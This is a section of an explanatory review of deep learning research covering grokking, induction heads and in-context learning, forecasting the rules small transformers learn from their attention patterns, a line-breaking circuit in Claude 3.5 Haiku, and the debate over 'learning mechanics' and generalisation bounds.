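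### Grokking without weight decay

The main difficulty for circuit efficiency is that Power and colleagues, and later Thilak and colleagues, observed grokking without weight decay. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself has a similar bias toward efficient circuits, and that the speed of the transition depends on the sum of the two effects. This would explain why weaker weight decay usually delays grokking but does not always prevent it. The suggestion is plausible, but they did not test it, and it makes the theory harder to refute.

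Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, claim to refute the role of weight decay. They trained small transformers without it and saw grokking while the weight norm was still rising. But these networks learned by distillation, in which a student network imitates a teacher's output probabilities, which carry information that the bare answers do not. The teacher had already grokked addition or subtraction with a different modulus. Without distillation or weight decay, their networks did not grok within 15,000 passes. The result supports only the weaker conclusion that a network can reach the general rule without weight decay if it learns from such a teacher.

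*Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that networks trained without weight decay generalised, but lost their test accuracy on the original dataset after very long training. The theory as Varma and colleagues stated it does not cover this "anti-grokking". It is a problem for their proposed extension, however, because a built-in preference for the efficient circuit should have kept the networks generalising.

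### The length of the delay

Circuit efficiency determines where a network ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. We can roughly estimate the delay by assuming that weight decay is the only force left once the training loss is near zero. The weights then shrink exponentially, and the time they take to reach the right size is inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, so doubling the weight decay should halve the delay.

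*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) fitted a power law to 297 runs that grokked and found a weaker effect. Doubling the weight decay shortened the time to generalise by about 36%, while doubling the training fraction shortened it by about 75%. The law accounts for 73% of the variation, but its exponents come from the fit rather than from a theory.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) comes closer to a derivation. For each strength of weight decay, it predicts the learning rate at which a network will grok within a fixed training time. On a logarithmic plot of learning rate against weight decay, the measured boundary has a slope of −1.17. The theoretical curve has a slope of −0.90 after the researchers fitted one overall factor, so the theory gets the direction right and the steepness roughly right.

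### What rival accounts predict differently

Kumar and colleagues explain grokking as a late exit from the lazy regime. As *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes it, the network first fits its training data with nearly fixed features and only later learns features that reveal the general rule. This explanation does not require weight decay, which gives it an advantage over circuit efficiency. It also implies that the delay should depend on how lazy the network is at the start.

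That fits results outside arithmetic. The position paper *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) says researchers have produced grokking on other kinds of data only by greatly increasing the initial weights, which tends to make a network lazier. Varma and colleagues' theory is also compatible with this, since large initial weights could slow the learning of the generalising circuit. The two accounts differ more clearly on ungrokking. The lazy-to-rich account alone gives no obvious reason why a network that has already learned good features would lose them when someone removes training examples.

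Rubin and colleagues describe grokking in two-layer networks that learn from a teacher as a first-order phase transition, in which a system switches abruptly from one state to another, as water does when it freezes. Such transitions often depend on the starting state. Very pure water, for example, can stay liquid below its freezing point. This dependence could explain why grokked networks keep the rule with fewer examples than a new network needs to find it. The efficiency argument does not explain this difference. The difference alone is weak evidence for a phase transition, though, because the new network may not have been trained for long enough.

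Cullen and colleagues compare the memorising and generalising solutions by their LLCs. They propose that a network groks when it moves from a higher-LLC solution to a lower-LLC one, and that the timing depends on the details of optimisation. Since both solutions have almost no training loss, the preference for a lower LLC should not depend on the dataset size, so the account can explain ungrokking only if the memorising solution's LLC changes with the number of examples.

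Cullen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with a squaring activation on addition modulo 53. Over 100 seeds, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell as test accuracy improved, although the estimate used only training data. This agrees with their proposal, but their formulas give the opposite ranking. For a modulus p and K hidden neurons, they put the LLC of the memorising solution at no more than pK/2 and that of a typical generalising solution at K(3p − 1)/2. With p = 53 and K = 1,024, these are about 27,000 and 81,000, so the generalising solution appears more complex. The comparison is uneven because the memorising formula treats the first layer as fixed. They also note that a solution with fewer distinct neurons would have a lower LLC than the formula gives. No one has yet calculated that value for a trained network, so the proposed ranking still depends on the estimates.

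Another competing explanation compares the speeds of memorising and generalising instead of their efficiencies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) locates the onset of grokking at the model size where the measured times for the two cross. But when the researchers varied weight decay, only 19 of 42 combinations gave usable results, and in those the crossing point predicted the onset no better than the modulus and weight decay alone.

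### Later tests of the critical size

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, repeated the addition task with transformers of different widths, using 11 seeds for each setting. They again found semi-grokking, and wider networks needed fewer examples to generalise. Their main curves average over seeds, so intermediate accuracy could come from a mix of networks that grokked and networks that did not. However, the paper also shows a single run with partial accuracy.

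Huang and colleagues used the critical dataset size to make a new prediction about double descent. A very narrow network cannot memorise all its training data, so it has to generalise in part. A wider one can memorise all the data and does not generalise, while a still wider one has a lower critical size and groks. With a small enough dataset, test accuracy should therefore rise, fall and rise again as the network widens, and it did. They also reasoned that a harder rule would raise the critical size and make the dip more obvious. Replacing a + b with (a + b)² had that effect with 3,000 training examples.

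The measured thresholds for modular addition differ widely. Zhu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective*, also trained a one-layer transformer on this task. The results below are for modulus 113 except where stated:

| Experiment | Training examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Varma and colleagues, starting from a grokked network | 800–1,000 | about 70% test accuracy |
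| Varma and colleagues, starting from random weights | about 2,000 | about 70% in one run |
| Zhu and colleagues | 1,500 | below 50% |
| Zhu and colleagues | 2,000 | about 100% |
| Huang and colleagues, width 64 | 3,000 | nearly 100% |
| Huang and colleagues, width 32 | 4,000 | nearly 100% |
| Singh and colleagues, modulus 107 | up to about 2,860 | no grokking without distillation |

Some of this variation comes from network width and some from training length. Singh and colleagues stopped after at most 30,000 passes, while Varma and colleagues continued for tens of millions. If a network has not generalised by the end of an experiment, its training set may be below the critical size or the network may just be slow to generalise, and the theory gives no estimate of how long to train before concluding which.

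Zhu and colleagues then looked for a critical size in language by training one-layer transformers to classify IMDB film reviews and Yelp business reviews as positive or negative. To induce grokking, they multiplied the initial weights by 10 and used weak weight decay. On IMDB, test accuracy stayed near 50% until about 350,000 steps and then jumped to 87%.

The transition was much more gradual than in arithmetic. With less IMDB data, networks still reached about 67% accuracy, and cutting the Yelp data to a tenth lowered performance by only about 5%. This would be expected if language has many partly useful rules between pure memorising and full generalising. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation of the sharp transition depends on the absence of such intermediate circuits.

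Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models needed more data, the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found for addition. The efficiency argument can't be used to decide which is right, because it doesn't cover how width affects the efficiency of either circuit. Zhu and colleagues did not measure efficiency or retrain their networks on smaller datasets. Their experiments show that small language classifiers can have a data threshold under unusual settings, but they don't test whether circuit efficiency causes it.

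### Answers to the five questions

1. Researchers already knew about grokking, so the theory's account of it is a retrodiction. Ungrokking and its independence from weight decay were advance predictions, though Varma and colleagues reported them in the same paper as the tests. They also predicted semi-grokking, but only as one of two possible outcomes.

2. The predictions about direction needed no measurements from trained networks. The critical size did, because the theory supplies no value for it.

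3. The main target was a training statistic, the test accuracy after long training. The efficiency measurements concerned internal structure.

4. The networks were one-layer transformers that learned arithmetic or the algebra of permutations from at most a few thousand to about 13,000 examples. The language experiments used small classifiers with inflated initial weights.

5. Ungrokking matched the prediction closely in form, with a sharp threshold that barely moved with weight decay, and it appeared in further tasks. Semi-grokking was clear in at least 6 of 200 runs, and Huang and colleagues observed it independently. Estimates of the critical size for modular addition differ by a factor of about four.

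## Circuits in language models: predicting behaviour on unseen inputs

Varma and colleagues needed to know very little about how two circuits worked to predict which one a network would keep. A researcher who knows how a circuit works can try to predict something more specific, such as what the network will output for inputs nobody has tried. The best-known circuit in language models is a small one that copies text. Researchers understand the copying well but disagree about how much of a large model's behaviour it explains.

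### How an induction head copies

At every token, each attention head in a transformer computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with another list, called a key, at each earlier token. It then passes on information from the tokens whose keys match best.

Suppose a text begins "Mia Park met Leo. Mia". An induction head makes "Park" more likely as the next token, in three steps:

1. In an earlier layer, another head copies information about each token to the token after it. The representation of "Park" now also records that "Mia" came just before.
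2. At the second "Mia", the induction head's query matches keys that record a preceding "Mia". The best match is "Park".
3. The induction head copies "Park" forward, which raises its logit.

The second step uses the result of the first, so an ordinary transformer needs at least two attention layers to do this.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, identified induction heads by feeding networks a sequence of random tokens twice. A head qualifies if, during the repeat, it attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit. This behaviour does not depend on which tokens are involved, so it also works on sequences that never appeared in the training text.

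The same rule implies that a network will make mistakes when a word is followed by something different from what followed it earlier. In the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Potter" does. Once induction heads had formed, the networks were better at completing later mentions of "the Dursleys" but worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs". Olsson and colleagues found this by comparing networks from before and after the heads formed, so the result illustrates the mechanism but doesn't test a prediction made in advance.

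### Evidence for a role in in-context learning

Language models predict tokens late in a text better than tokens near the start, because they have more context to use. Olsson and colleagues call this in-context learning and measure it as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. A difference of 0.4 nats means that the correct token typically gets about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. They proposed that induction heads, including some that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most of this improvement in transformers of every size. They gave six arguments:

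| Argument | Type of evidence | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| The heads form when in-context learning improves | Correlation | Small and large networks |
| A change of design that makes the heads easier to form moves the improvement too | Prediction tested by intervention | Mainly small networks |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Intervention | Small networks only |
| Some of the same heads also translate or match abstract patterns | Examples | Large networks |
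| The weights show how the heads copy | Reverse engineering | Small networks without neuron layers |
| Small and large networks develop in similar ways | Analogy | Large networks |

In-context learning rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, then stayed there. Induction heads appeared in the same period, when the loss curve also has a visible bump. But a third factor could have caused both the induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues suggest, for example, that networks might be learning at this point to combine layers in general, which would make many other mechanisms possible too.

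Their second argument tests this better. They changed the key k at position j to a mixture of the usual key and the one before it:

new kⱼ = s kⱼ + (1 − s) kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. This builds the first step of the circuit into the design, so an induction head needs only one layer. If these heads cause the improvement, one-layer networks should now show it, and deeper networks might show it earlier than before. Both happened, which also counts against the explanation based on combining layers, at least for the one-layer network, since it has no second attention layer.

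The strongest evidence came from removing induction heads from trained networks. In small networks made only of attention layers, this eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues regard the same experiment as only suggestive for small networks that also have ordinary neuron layers, and they did not run it on their largest models. For those models, they describe the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as correlational.

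### Other heads in larger models

Most people use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with another type, function vector heads, in 12 public models with 70 million to 7 billion weights.

To find function vector heads, researchers averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then ran the model on prompts with shuffled example answers, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced a head's output with its average. If the replacement made the correct answer more likely, the head must carry information about the task.

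In seven of the models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function vector heads did not overlap, and in the others the overlap was 5–15%. The two scores still correlate, with function vector heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Removing the top induction heads therefore also removes some heads that do both jobs. Yin and Steinhardt corrected for this by leaving the top heads of one type in place when they removed those of the other.

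With this correction, removing induction heads from models with over a billion weights lowered accuracy on few-example tasks about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap widened with model size. In the smallest model the two types mattered about equally, so studying only small models would have been misleading.

On the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, induction heads still had the larger effect in models with more than 345 million weights, though their lead shrank as models grew. Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis therefore does better on its own definition than on the common one. In the smallest models, however, removing either type of head affected this measure no more than removing random heads, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier results on small networks. The results may differ because of the networks'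 designs, since the earlier ones had at most a few layers, or because of the heads that Yin and Steinhardt left in place.

In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had started as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, which are simpler, help a network learn the more complex function vector heads. If so, induction heads could matter a great deal during training even if they matter very little afterwards. Testing this would require removing them while the network is still learning.

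### When induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a formula that gives the time of formation from the training settings. They trained transformers with 50 to 350 million weights on web text and added Pythia models of up to 7 billion. The number of updates before the heads begin to form is

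U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences in each update and C is the number of tokens in each sequence. Model size made no significant difference, so they left it out.

For batches of 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For batches of 512 such sequences, it gives about 780 updates but 407 million tokens. With larger batches, the heads therefore form after fewer updates but more tokens. This may explain why earlier papers disagreed so widely about how much training text a network needs before the heads form.

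The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but Aoyama and colleagues fitted all three constants to observed formation times by least squares. The formula extends a fitted curve, like the engineer's forecast in the opening section, and nobody has derived the exponents, 0.37 and 0.62, from the workings of the circuit. The exponents may also be specific to ordinary text. They cite another group's finding that the heads formed later with longer sequences on an artificial recall task, where a longer sequence mainly makes the right token harder to find.

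Their experiments on the training data relate more closely to the mechanism. Copying helps only if pairs of tokens recur, so they trained 60 networks on generated text, varying how often a token reappears and how reliably it is then followed by the same token as before. The heads formed only when both were high enough, and reliability mattered more than frequency. Along the fitted boundary, if 10% of tokens are reappearances, the same token must follow about 37% of the time; if only 1% are, about 89%. The direction of this effect follows from the circuit and agrees with the *Patterning* experiment on repeated phrases, but the numbers again come from a fit.

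### Two tasks with a hidden choice of rule

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, tried to predict how a particular network will treat unfamiliar inputs, which none of the work above does. They trained many networks on tasks where two rules each fit all the training data, and tried to use each network's attention on familiar inputs to predict which rule it would apply to unfamiliar ones.

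The first task is the bracket classification that Wang and Murfet later used, with Nested and Equal-Count as the two rules. The unfamiliar strings, such as "())(()", have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are not correctly nested, so only Equal-Count accepts them.

Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers with one to three layers and at most 153,000 weights. They varied the number of heads, the weight decay, the starting weights and the order of the data. Every network classified at least 99% of held-out familiar strings correctly, but their answers to the unfamiliar strings fell into distinct groups:

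- 66 networks accepted every unfamiliar string, as Equal-Count requires. Of these, 61 had only one layer.
- 28 networks rejected at least 90% of them, which is close to Nested. All had two or three layers.
- 18 networks looked only at the first bracket and accepted the string if it was an opening one. These all had one layer and no weight decay.

Many of the remaining networks gave mixed answers. The third group is odd because a network that used this rule on familiar strings would get many of them wrong. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to override it only on the kinds of string they had seen.

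The second task is to turn an English statement into a question. For example, "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" becomes "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" A network can get this right by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the first auxiliary is "doesn't" and the main clause's is "does". Li and colleagues studied 79 transformers with about 19 million weights each, which differed essentially only in their random seeds. All 79 formed familiar questions perfectly, but they split into two groups on the unfamiliar sentences.

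### Forecasting the rule from attention

A network that applies Nested must detect any point where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. In the familiar string "())(((", this happens at the third bracket. Li and colleagues called such a bracket a violation and measured how much attention each head paid from the end-of-string marker to each bracket. They counted a head as hierarchical if its attention cleanly separated violations from other brackets in at least 80% of the strings that contained both. They predicted that a network with at least one hierarchical head would apply Nested to the unfamiliar strings.

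Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected more than half of the unfamiliar strings. The method missed about a third of the networks that rejected that many, which is understandable because a network can also check nesting with nearly even attention.

Li and colleagues then compared this with other methods of prediction on networks left out of the fitting. The scores below are the probability that a method ranks a random Nested network above a random network of another kind, so 0.5 is no better than chance:

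| Information used | Random held-out networks | Unseen combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For an ordinary held-out network, the training settings alone gave the best forecast. Attention became useful when the settings were new, but its forecasts were also less accurate there. The hierarchical head drew on the researchers' understanding of nesting and was easier to interpret, but in both tests it predicted slightly less accurately than general statistics such as the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the end of the string.

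In the question task, Li and colleagues looked for attention heads in the first three layers that put more than 20% of their attention on the main auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 59 networks with such a head, 76% used the main-clause rule on unfamiliar sentences, and 85% of the networks that used this rule had the head. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 networks used the rule. Predicting that every network would use it would have been right for 67% of them, compared with about 72% for predictions based on whether a network had the head.

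The result may be weaker partly because the main auxiliary always comes first in the familiar sentences. A head that attends to it there could be tracking the main clause or just the first auxiliary, so the pattern is not clear evidence for either rule. Violations are more informative because a network that only compares totals does not need to single them out.

### A pattern that suppresses the rule it predicts

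Researchers usually disable a component to test whether it causes a behaviour. Li and colleagues made every head attend equally to the earlier tokens, which removes every attention pattern but leaves the rest of the network unchanged.

The effect of evening out the attention depended on the type of hierarchical head. Violation-detecting heads always attend more to violations. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only if the last bracket is itself a violation, and otherwise attend to the other brackets. Both types were more common in networks that used Nested. Evening out the attention made networks with violation-detecting heads less likely to apply Nested, as expected, but made networks with sign-matching heads more likely to apply it. The sign-matching pattern therefore seems to suppress Nested, even though its presence predicts that a network uses the rule. Disabling one head at a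 time gave the same result, as did replacing each head's attention with its average pattern.

Something can predict an outcome while working against it, as the presence of fire engines predicts a fire. Li and colleagues suggest that sign-matching heads may be a side effect of learning Nested, or that they work properly on familiar strings and malfunction on new ones.

This result is limited because the comparison sorted the heads by their attention to unfamiliar strings, whereas the forecasts used attention to familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on unfamiliar ones. When Li and colleagues instead sorted the heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, disabling the attention of either type tended to reduce the use of Nested. The heads that suppress the rule are therefore not exactly the heads used for the forecasts.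 In the question task, disabling the relevant heads changed almost nothing, so that pattern modestly predicts the rule but is not needed for it. Li and colleagues accept that their bracket result shows only that a predictive pattern can work against the behaviour it predicts, not that this is common.

The experiment also shows that a causal test using only familiar strings can make attention patterns seem unimportant when they matter for unfamiliar ones. Evening out the attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, but it often had large effects on unfamiliar strings. The correlation between the two effects was just 0.24.

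In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue for a stricter standard, under which claims about a network's internals must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They judge that attention patterns currently meet none of these criteria. The bracket results show that attention patterns can be predictive, at least in small networks. But Lee and colleagues also want to use interpretation to repair faults, and a marker is a poor guide to repairs. An engineer who strengthened sign-matching heads to encourage Nested would probably make it less likely.

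Causal features may also be better predictors than markers. Li and colleagues cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that features with a causal role on familiar inputs predicted errors on unfamiliar inputs better than features without one. To use a marker, researchers must also first establish its correlation with behaviour across many similar networks. They could train 270 bracket classifiers to do this, but nobody trains 270 versions of a frontier language model, so a forecast for a single large model has to come from understanding the mechanism.

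### Optical illusions for a language model

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, first published online in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to infer the width from earlier lines and keep track of the number of characters.

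In one example the width is 50 characters and the current line has reached 42. Adding a space and "tin" takes it to 46, so the word fits. Adding a space and "aluminum" takes it to 51, so the model should start a new line. Gurnee and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Early layers add up the lengths of the tokens. They represent the count as a position along a curve, which lies almost entirely within six dimensions of the model's internal representation.
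2. Attention heads compare this position with a similar curve for the line width. Each head responds to a different range of remaining space, and together they give a precise estimate.
3. Later layers compare the remaining space with the length of the word that the model is about to write.

If this account is right, replacing the representation of 42 characters with that of another count should change where the model breaks the line. Gurnee and colleagues made this replacement at the last two tokens, and changing only the six dimensions was enough to move the line break. Erasing those dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise.

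They also tested the account by changing the text. They found character sequences, which they call "visual illusions", that divert particular attention heads and so disrupt the model's tracking of its position in the line. According to Li and colleagues, the team proposed this failure after inspecting attention patterns, then used it to check their causal account. The team therefore used a circuit to predict a large model's errors on specific inputs, without needing a population of similar models.

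The illusions mainly test the role of the attention heads, while the replacement experiment is better evidence for the curve. Both experiments concern a narrow skill that the model performs very well, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this may be why its circuit was so clear. They could also measure the relevant quantity exactly by counting characters. They warn that the geometric approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that nobody knows how to quantify. Forecasting when a model will give bad medical advice, for example, would be much harder.

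### Answers to the five questions

1. Olsson and colleagues already knew that one-layer networks lacked in-context learning, but the effect of the altered keys was new. The formation times in Aoyama and colleagues' formula were observations that they then fitted. In the bracket and question tasks, perfect performance on familiar inputs did not reveal which rule a network would apply to the rest. The line-breaking illusions were forecasts from a described circuit. In every case the same team made the prediction and tested it.

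2. All the forecasts about unfamiliar inputs used measurements of trained networks. Li and colleagues also chose thresholds for what counts as a relevant head. Aoyama and colleagues needed only two training settings for each new forecast, after fitting three constants.

3. Li and colleagues and Gurnee and colleagues predicted input-output behaviour. Li and colleagues predicted which rule a network would mostly follow, and only three of their 270 networks followed Nested on every unfamiliar string. Aoyama and colleagues predicted the formation of an internal structure, and Olsson and colleagues a training statistic.

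4. The bracket networks had at most 153,000 weights and the question networks about 19 million. Yin and Steinhardt removed heads from models of up to 7 billion. Gurnee and colleagues worked on a commercial model, but on a single skill.

5. Hierarchical heads identified Nested networks with few false alarms but missed about a third of them, and the forecast for questions was only slightly better than always guessing the commoner rule. Yin and Steinhardt's independent work limits the claim about induction heads in large models. Outsiders cannot repeat the internal measurements on Claude, because Anthropic has not released its weights.

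## The dispute over what deep learning theory has achieved

Gurnee and colleagues put a great deal of work into one skill of one model. Simon and colleagues instead want a theory that covers training in general and leaves the details of single networks to others. Their April 2026 paper started an argument on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, about how much of this theory exists and what it is good for.

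### The case for a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues call the theory "learning mechanics", because training moves a model through the space of possible weights much as forces move an object through physical space. They want it to predict averages over many weights and examples, precisely enough for an experiment to refute it. Guarantees for the worst case interest them less. They give five kinds of evidence that the theory is emerging, and they also list ten open problems, several of which concern the same topics:

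| Evidence | Example | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable models | Deep linear networks, kernel regression | A general solvable model that is nonlinear in both its weights and its inputs |
| Limits | Infinite width | Whether finite networks really are approximations to infinite ones |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | The values of scaling exponents, and why curvature rises during training |
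| Rules for hyperparameters | muP | Why Adam trains language models better than plain gradient descent |
| Universal behaviour | Different diffusion models that draw nearly the same image from the same noise | How to measure whether two networks have similar representations |

They compare learning mechanics to physics, the study of circuits to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities and personality to psychology. They don't expect to explain a whole language model soon, but for now they hope to find "local theories" of parts of the training process.

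Their claims are refutable in principle. For example, they suggest that most practical networks are noisy, finite approximations to infinite ones, so finite size saves computation but usually reduces performance. A general benefit of finite size that engineers could not get any other way would refute this. In tests by Vyas and colleagues, finite networks beat their infinite-width kernels. That result does not refute the claim, because networks can still learn features in other infinite limits.

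The paper is advocacy by people with a stake in the field. Its 14 authors include Kamb, Karkada, Bordelon and Jacot, whose theories appear in earlier sections. In an interview with Imbue, an AI company that funds Simon's research, Kunin said the paper covers the approaches its authors found most promising and is not a comprehensive review.

### The edge of stability

Their best example of a regularity that researchers found first and explained later concerns sharpness, the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. Suppose the loss in one direction is ½Sx², where S is the curvature and x the distance from the minimum. One step of gradient descent gives

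x(t+1) = (1 − ηS) x(t)

so x shrinks only if S is below 2/η. With η = 0.02, the limit is 100. At S = 90 each step multiplies x by −0.8, and the oscillation dies away. At S = 110 the factor is −1.2, and after 20 steps x is 38 times as large.

By this reasoning, an engineer should keep the learning rate small enough that the sharpness never reaches 2/η. In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen and colleagues trained networks of three designs at a range of learning rates, using the whole training set for every step. The sharpness climbed to 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but still fell over longer periods. Jastrzębski and colleagues had conjectured this pattern in 2020.

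Damian and colleagues explained the plateau in *Self-Stabilization* (2022). The sharpness S itself changes as the weights move in other directions. While x oscillates, the loss ½Sx² contributes ½x²∇S to the gradient, so each step also moves the weights towards lower sharpness and reduces S by about ½ηx²|∇S|². Meanwhile, ordinary descent on the rest of the loss raises S by some amount ηα per step. The two effects cancel when

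x² = 2α/|∇S|²

If S rises above 2/η, the oscillation grows until it brings S back below 2/η. The oscillation then fades and S climbs again.

Cohen and colleagues (2025) then averaged over the oscillations. With one unstable direction, the smoothed path of the weights follows

dθ/dt = −∇L − ½σ²∇S

where σ² is the average of x². The requirement that S stay at 2/η determines σ², which leaves nothing to fit. Simon and colleagues report that equations of this kind closely match the whole training trajectory of realistic networks for several optimisers.

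The plateau at 2/η was already known when the theory was developed, but the trajectories had not been used to develop it, and predicting a path through the space of weights is a much harder test than predicting a single plateau. However, Jeremy Cohen, who led this work, also co-wrote the assessment of it. Solving the equation also requires computing the gradient and curvature of the training loss at every point, which amounts to a smoother and more laborious way of training the network.

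The explanation also has gaps. Engineers almost never use the whole training set for each step, and theorists have extended the result to noisy training only in special cases. They have proved that sharpness rises in deep linear networks but have no quantitative explanation for realistic ones. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) derives the 2/η threshold in a new way, from the relation between consecutive steps. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that sharpness rises only if it starts below the level where it will settle and the effective learning rate allows it to increase.

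A theory of sharpness also does not explain why networks generalise. *thoughts on learning mechanics*, written by someone who works in the field and likes the paper, suggests that low sharpness probably only accompanies some more basic property of good solutions.

### A critical review and a partial retraction

*Quick Paper Review*, by the LessWrong contributor LawrenceC, grants that there may be some theory of deep learning but doubts that it will be broad or useful. LawrenceC mainly objects that researchers have mostly used learning mechanics to produce more learning mechanics, in order to "retrodict known empirical phenomena". LawrenceC considers muP an exception but argues that engineers could have found its rules by experiment or from a toy model.

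The complaint is fair to much of the work in this field, including the theories of double descent and of learning in stages, but not to the best of it. Nobody knew where the boundary of trainable depth lay until Schoenholz and colleagues calculated it, or which image a diffusion model would generate from a given sample of noise until theory predicted it. The short derivation for Adam given earlier supports LawrenceC's position on muP.

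Simon and colleagues can point to a few other uses, including a rule for batch size, the number of examples in each training step. If an engineer doubles the batch size and the learning rate together, plain noisy gradient descent follows nearly the same path. Engineers used this rule before theorists derived it by treating training as a continuous random process. Malladi and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to optimisers such as Adam and concluded that the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the batch size, so an engineer who doubles the batch size should raise the learning rate by about 41%. Simon and colleagues can also point to new optimisers, and to methods that use the neural tangent kernel to trace a model's output to particular training examples.

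It is hard to establish how much large companies rely on any of this, and both of the following accounts are second-hand. Simon told Imbue that muP "was used a lot around the GPT-4, GPT-5 era", while LawrenceC had heard from engineers that academic theory of this kind had not helped them with language models.

Three days after the review, LawrenceC withdrew part of it in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. LawrenceC had remembered muP as the achievement of one exceptional researcher, Greg Yang, but then read papers by Poole, Schoenholz and their colleagues on how signals pass through untrained networks, and found that they contained special cases of Yang's later theorems. Yang had also worked with Schoenholz. LawrenceC had missed the connection partly because two separate lines of research are both called "mean-field theory". LawrenceC concludes that at least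 one tradition has made cumulative progress and produced falsifiable predictions that held up in practice.

This retraction corrects the history but adds no new application. LawrenceC still sees no established explanation of why large networks generalise, why particular designs work or which features a network will learn. The correction does matter for judging the theory, because a method that several groups have extended and tested over years is less likely to have succeeded through one lucky guess.

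### Puzzles outside ordinary practice

Jeffares and van der Schaar make a different criticism in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, arguing that researchers devote too much effort to effects that engineers rarely encounter. Double descent generally does not appear in scaling studies of language models, probably because early stopping and other standard precautions prevent it. Attempts to produce grokking in realistic settings have failed so far.

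Their third example is the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large untrained network contains a much smaller one that would do equally well if trained alone. Experiments support it, but the known way to find the small network is to train the large one first, so finding it saves no training. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the hypothesis, no longer recommends it as a research topic. The papers that introduced these three effects had 7,272 citations between them by June 2025.

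Jeffares and van der Schaar judge an explanation by its eventual usefulness. They consider a hypothesis worth little more than the solution to a puzzle if it explains only an effect that causes no trouble in practice. They still recommend using such effects to test broad theories, with preregistered predictions and more effort to reconcile rival explanations.

Simon and colleagues cite a good precedent for studying unrepresentative systems, the hydrogen atom, which is far simpler than most matter but taught physicists a great deal about it. The two positions in this dispute are closer than they look, because hydrogen was valuable for what it revealed about other atoms. By that standard, the ungrokking experiments were a good use of grokking, because they tested a general claim about which circuits training favours. Whether the claim holds outside small arithmetic tasks remains to be shown.

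### Why generalisation bounds failed

Before 2016, most theorists of deep learning were trying to prove generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network can do on new examples than on its training data. In a simple version, there are H possible functions and n training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every one of the functions satisfies

test error ≤ training error + √((ln H + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

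Theorists call this approach uniform convergence, because the limit holds for all the functions at once. A network with a million 32-bit weights has up to 2^32,000,000 settings, so ln H can be as large as 22 million. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the last term is then about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1 anyway, so the bound, though true, doesn't narrow the range of possible error rates.

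Theorists hoped to improve on this by proving that gradient descent reaches only a simple subset of the possible functions. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, another of LawrenceC's essays, describes how Zhang and colleagues (2016) undermined that hope. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and trained standard networks on them as usual. The training loss still fell almost to zero, taking only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. On ImageNet, a network reached 95.2% accuracy on randomly labelled training images.

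A network that fits random training labels perfectly can still only guess the labels of new images, so with ten classes its test error is 90%. A bound that depends only on the network's design and the training method has to cover this case as well as ordinary training, so it must allow a gap of 90 percentage points between training and test error for both.

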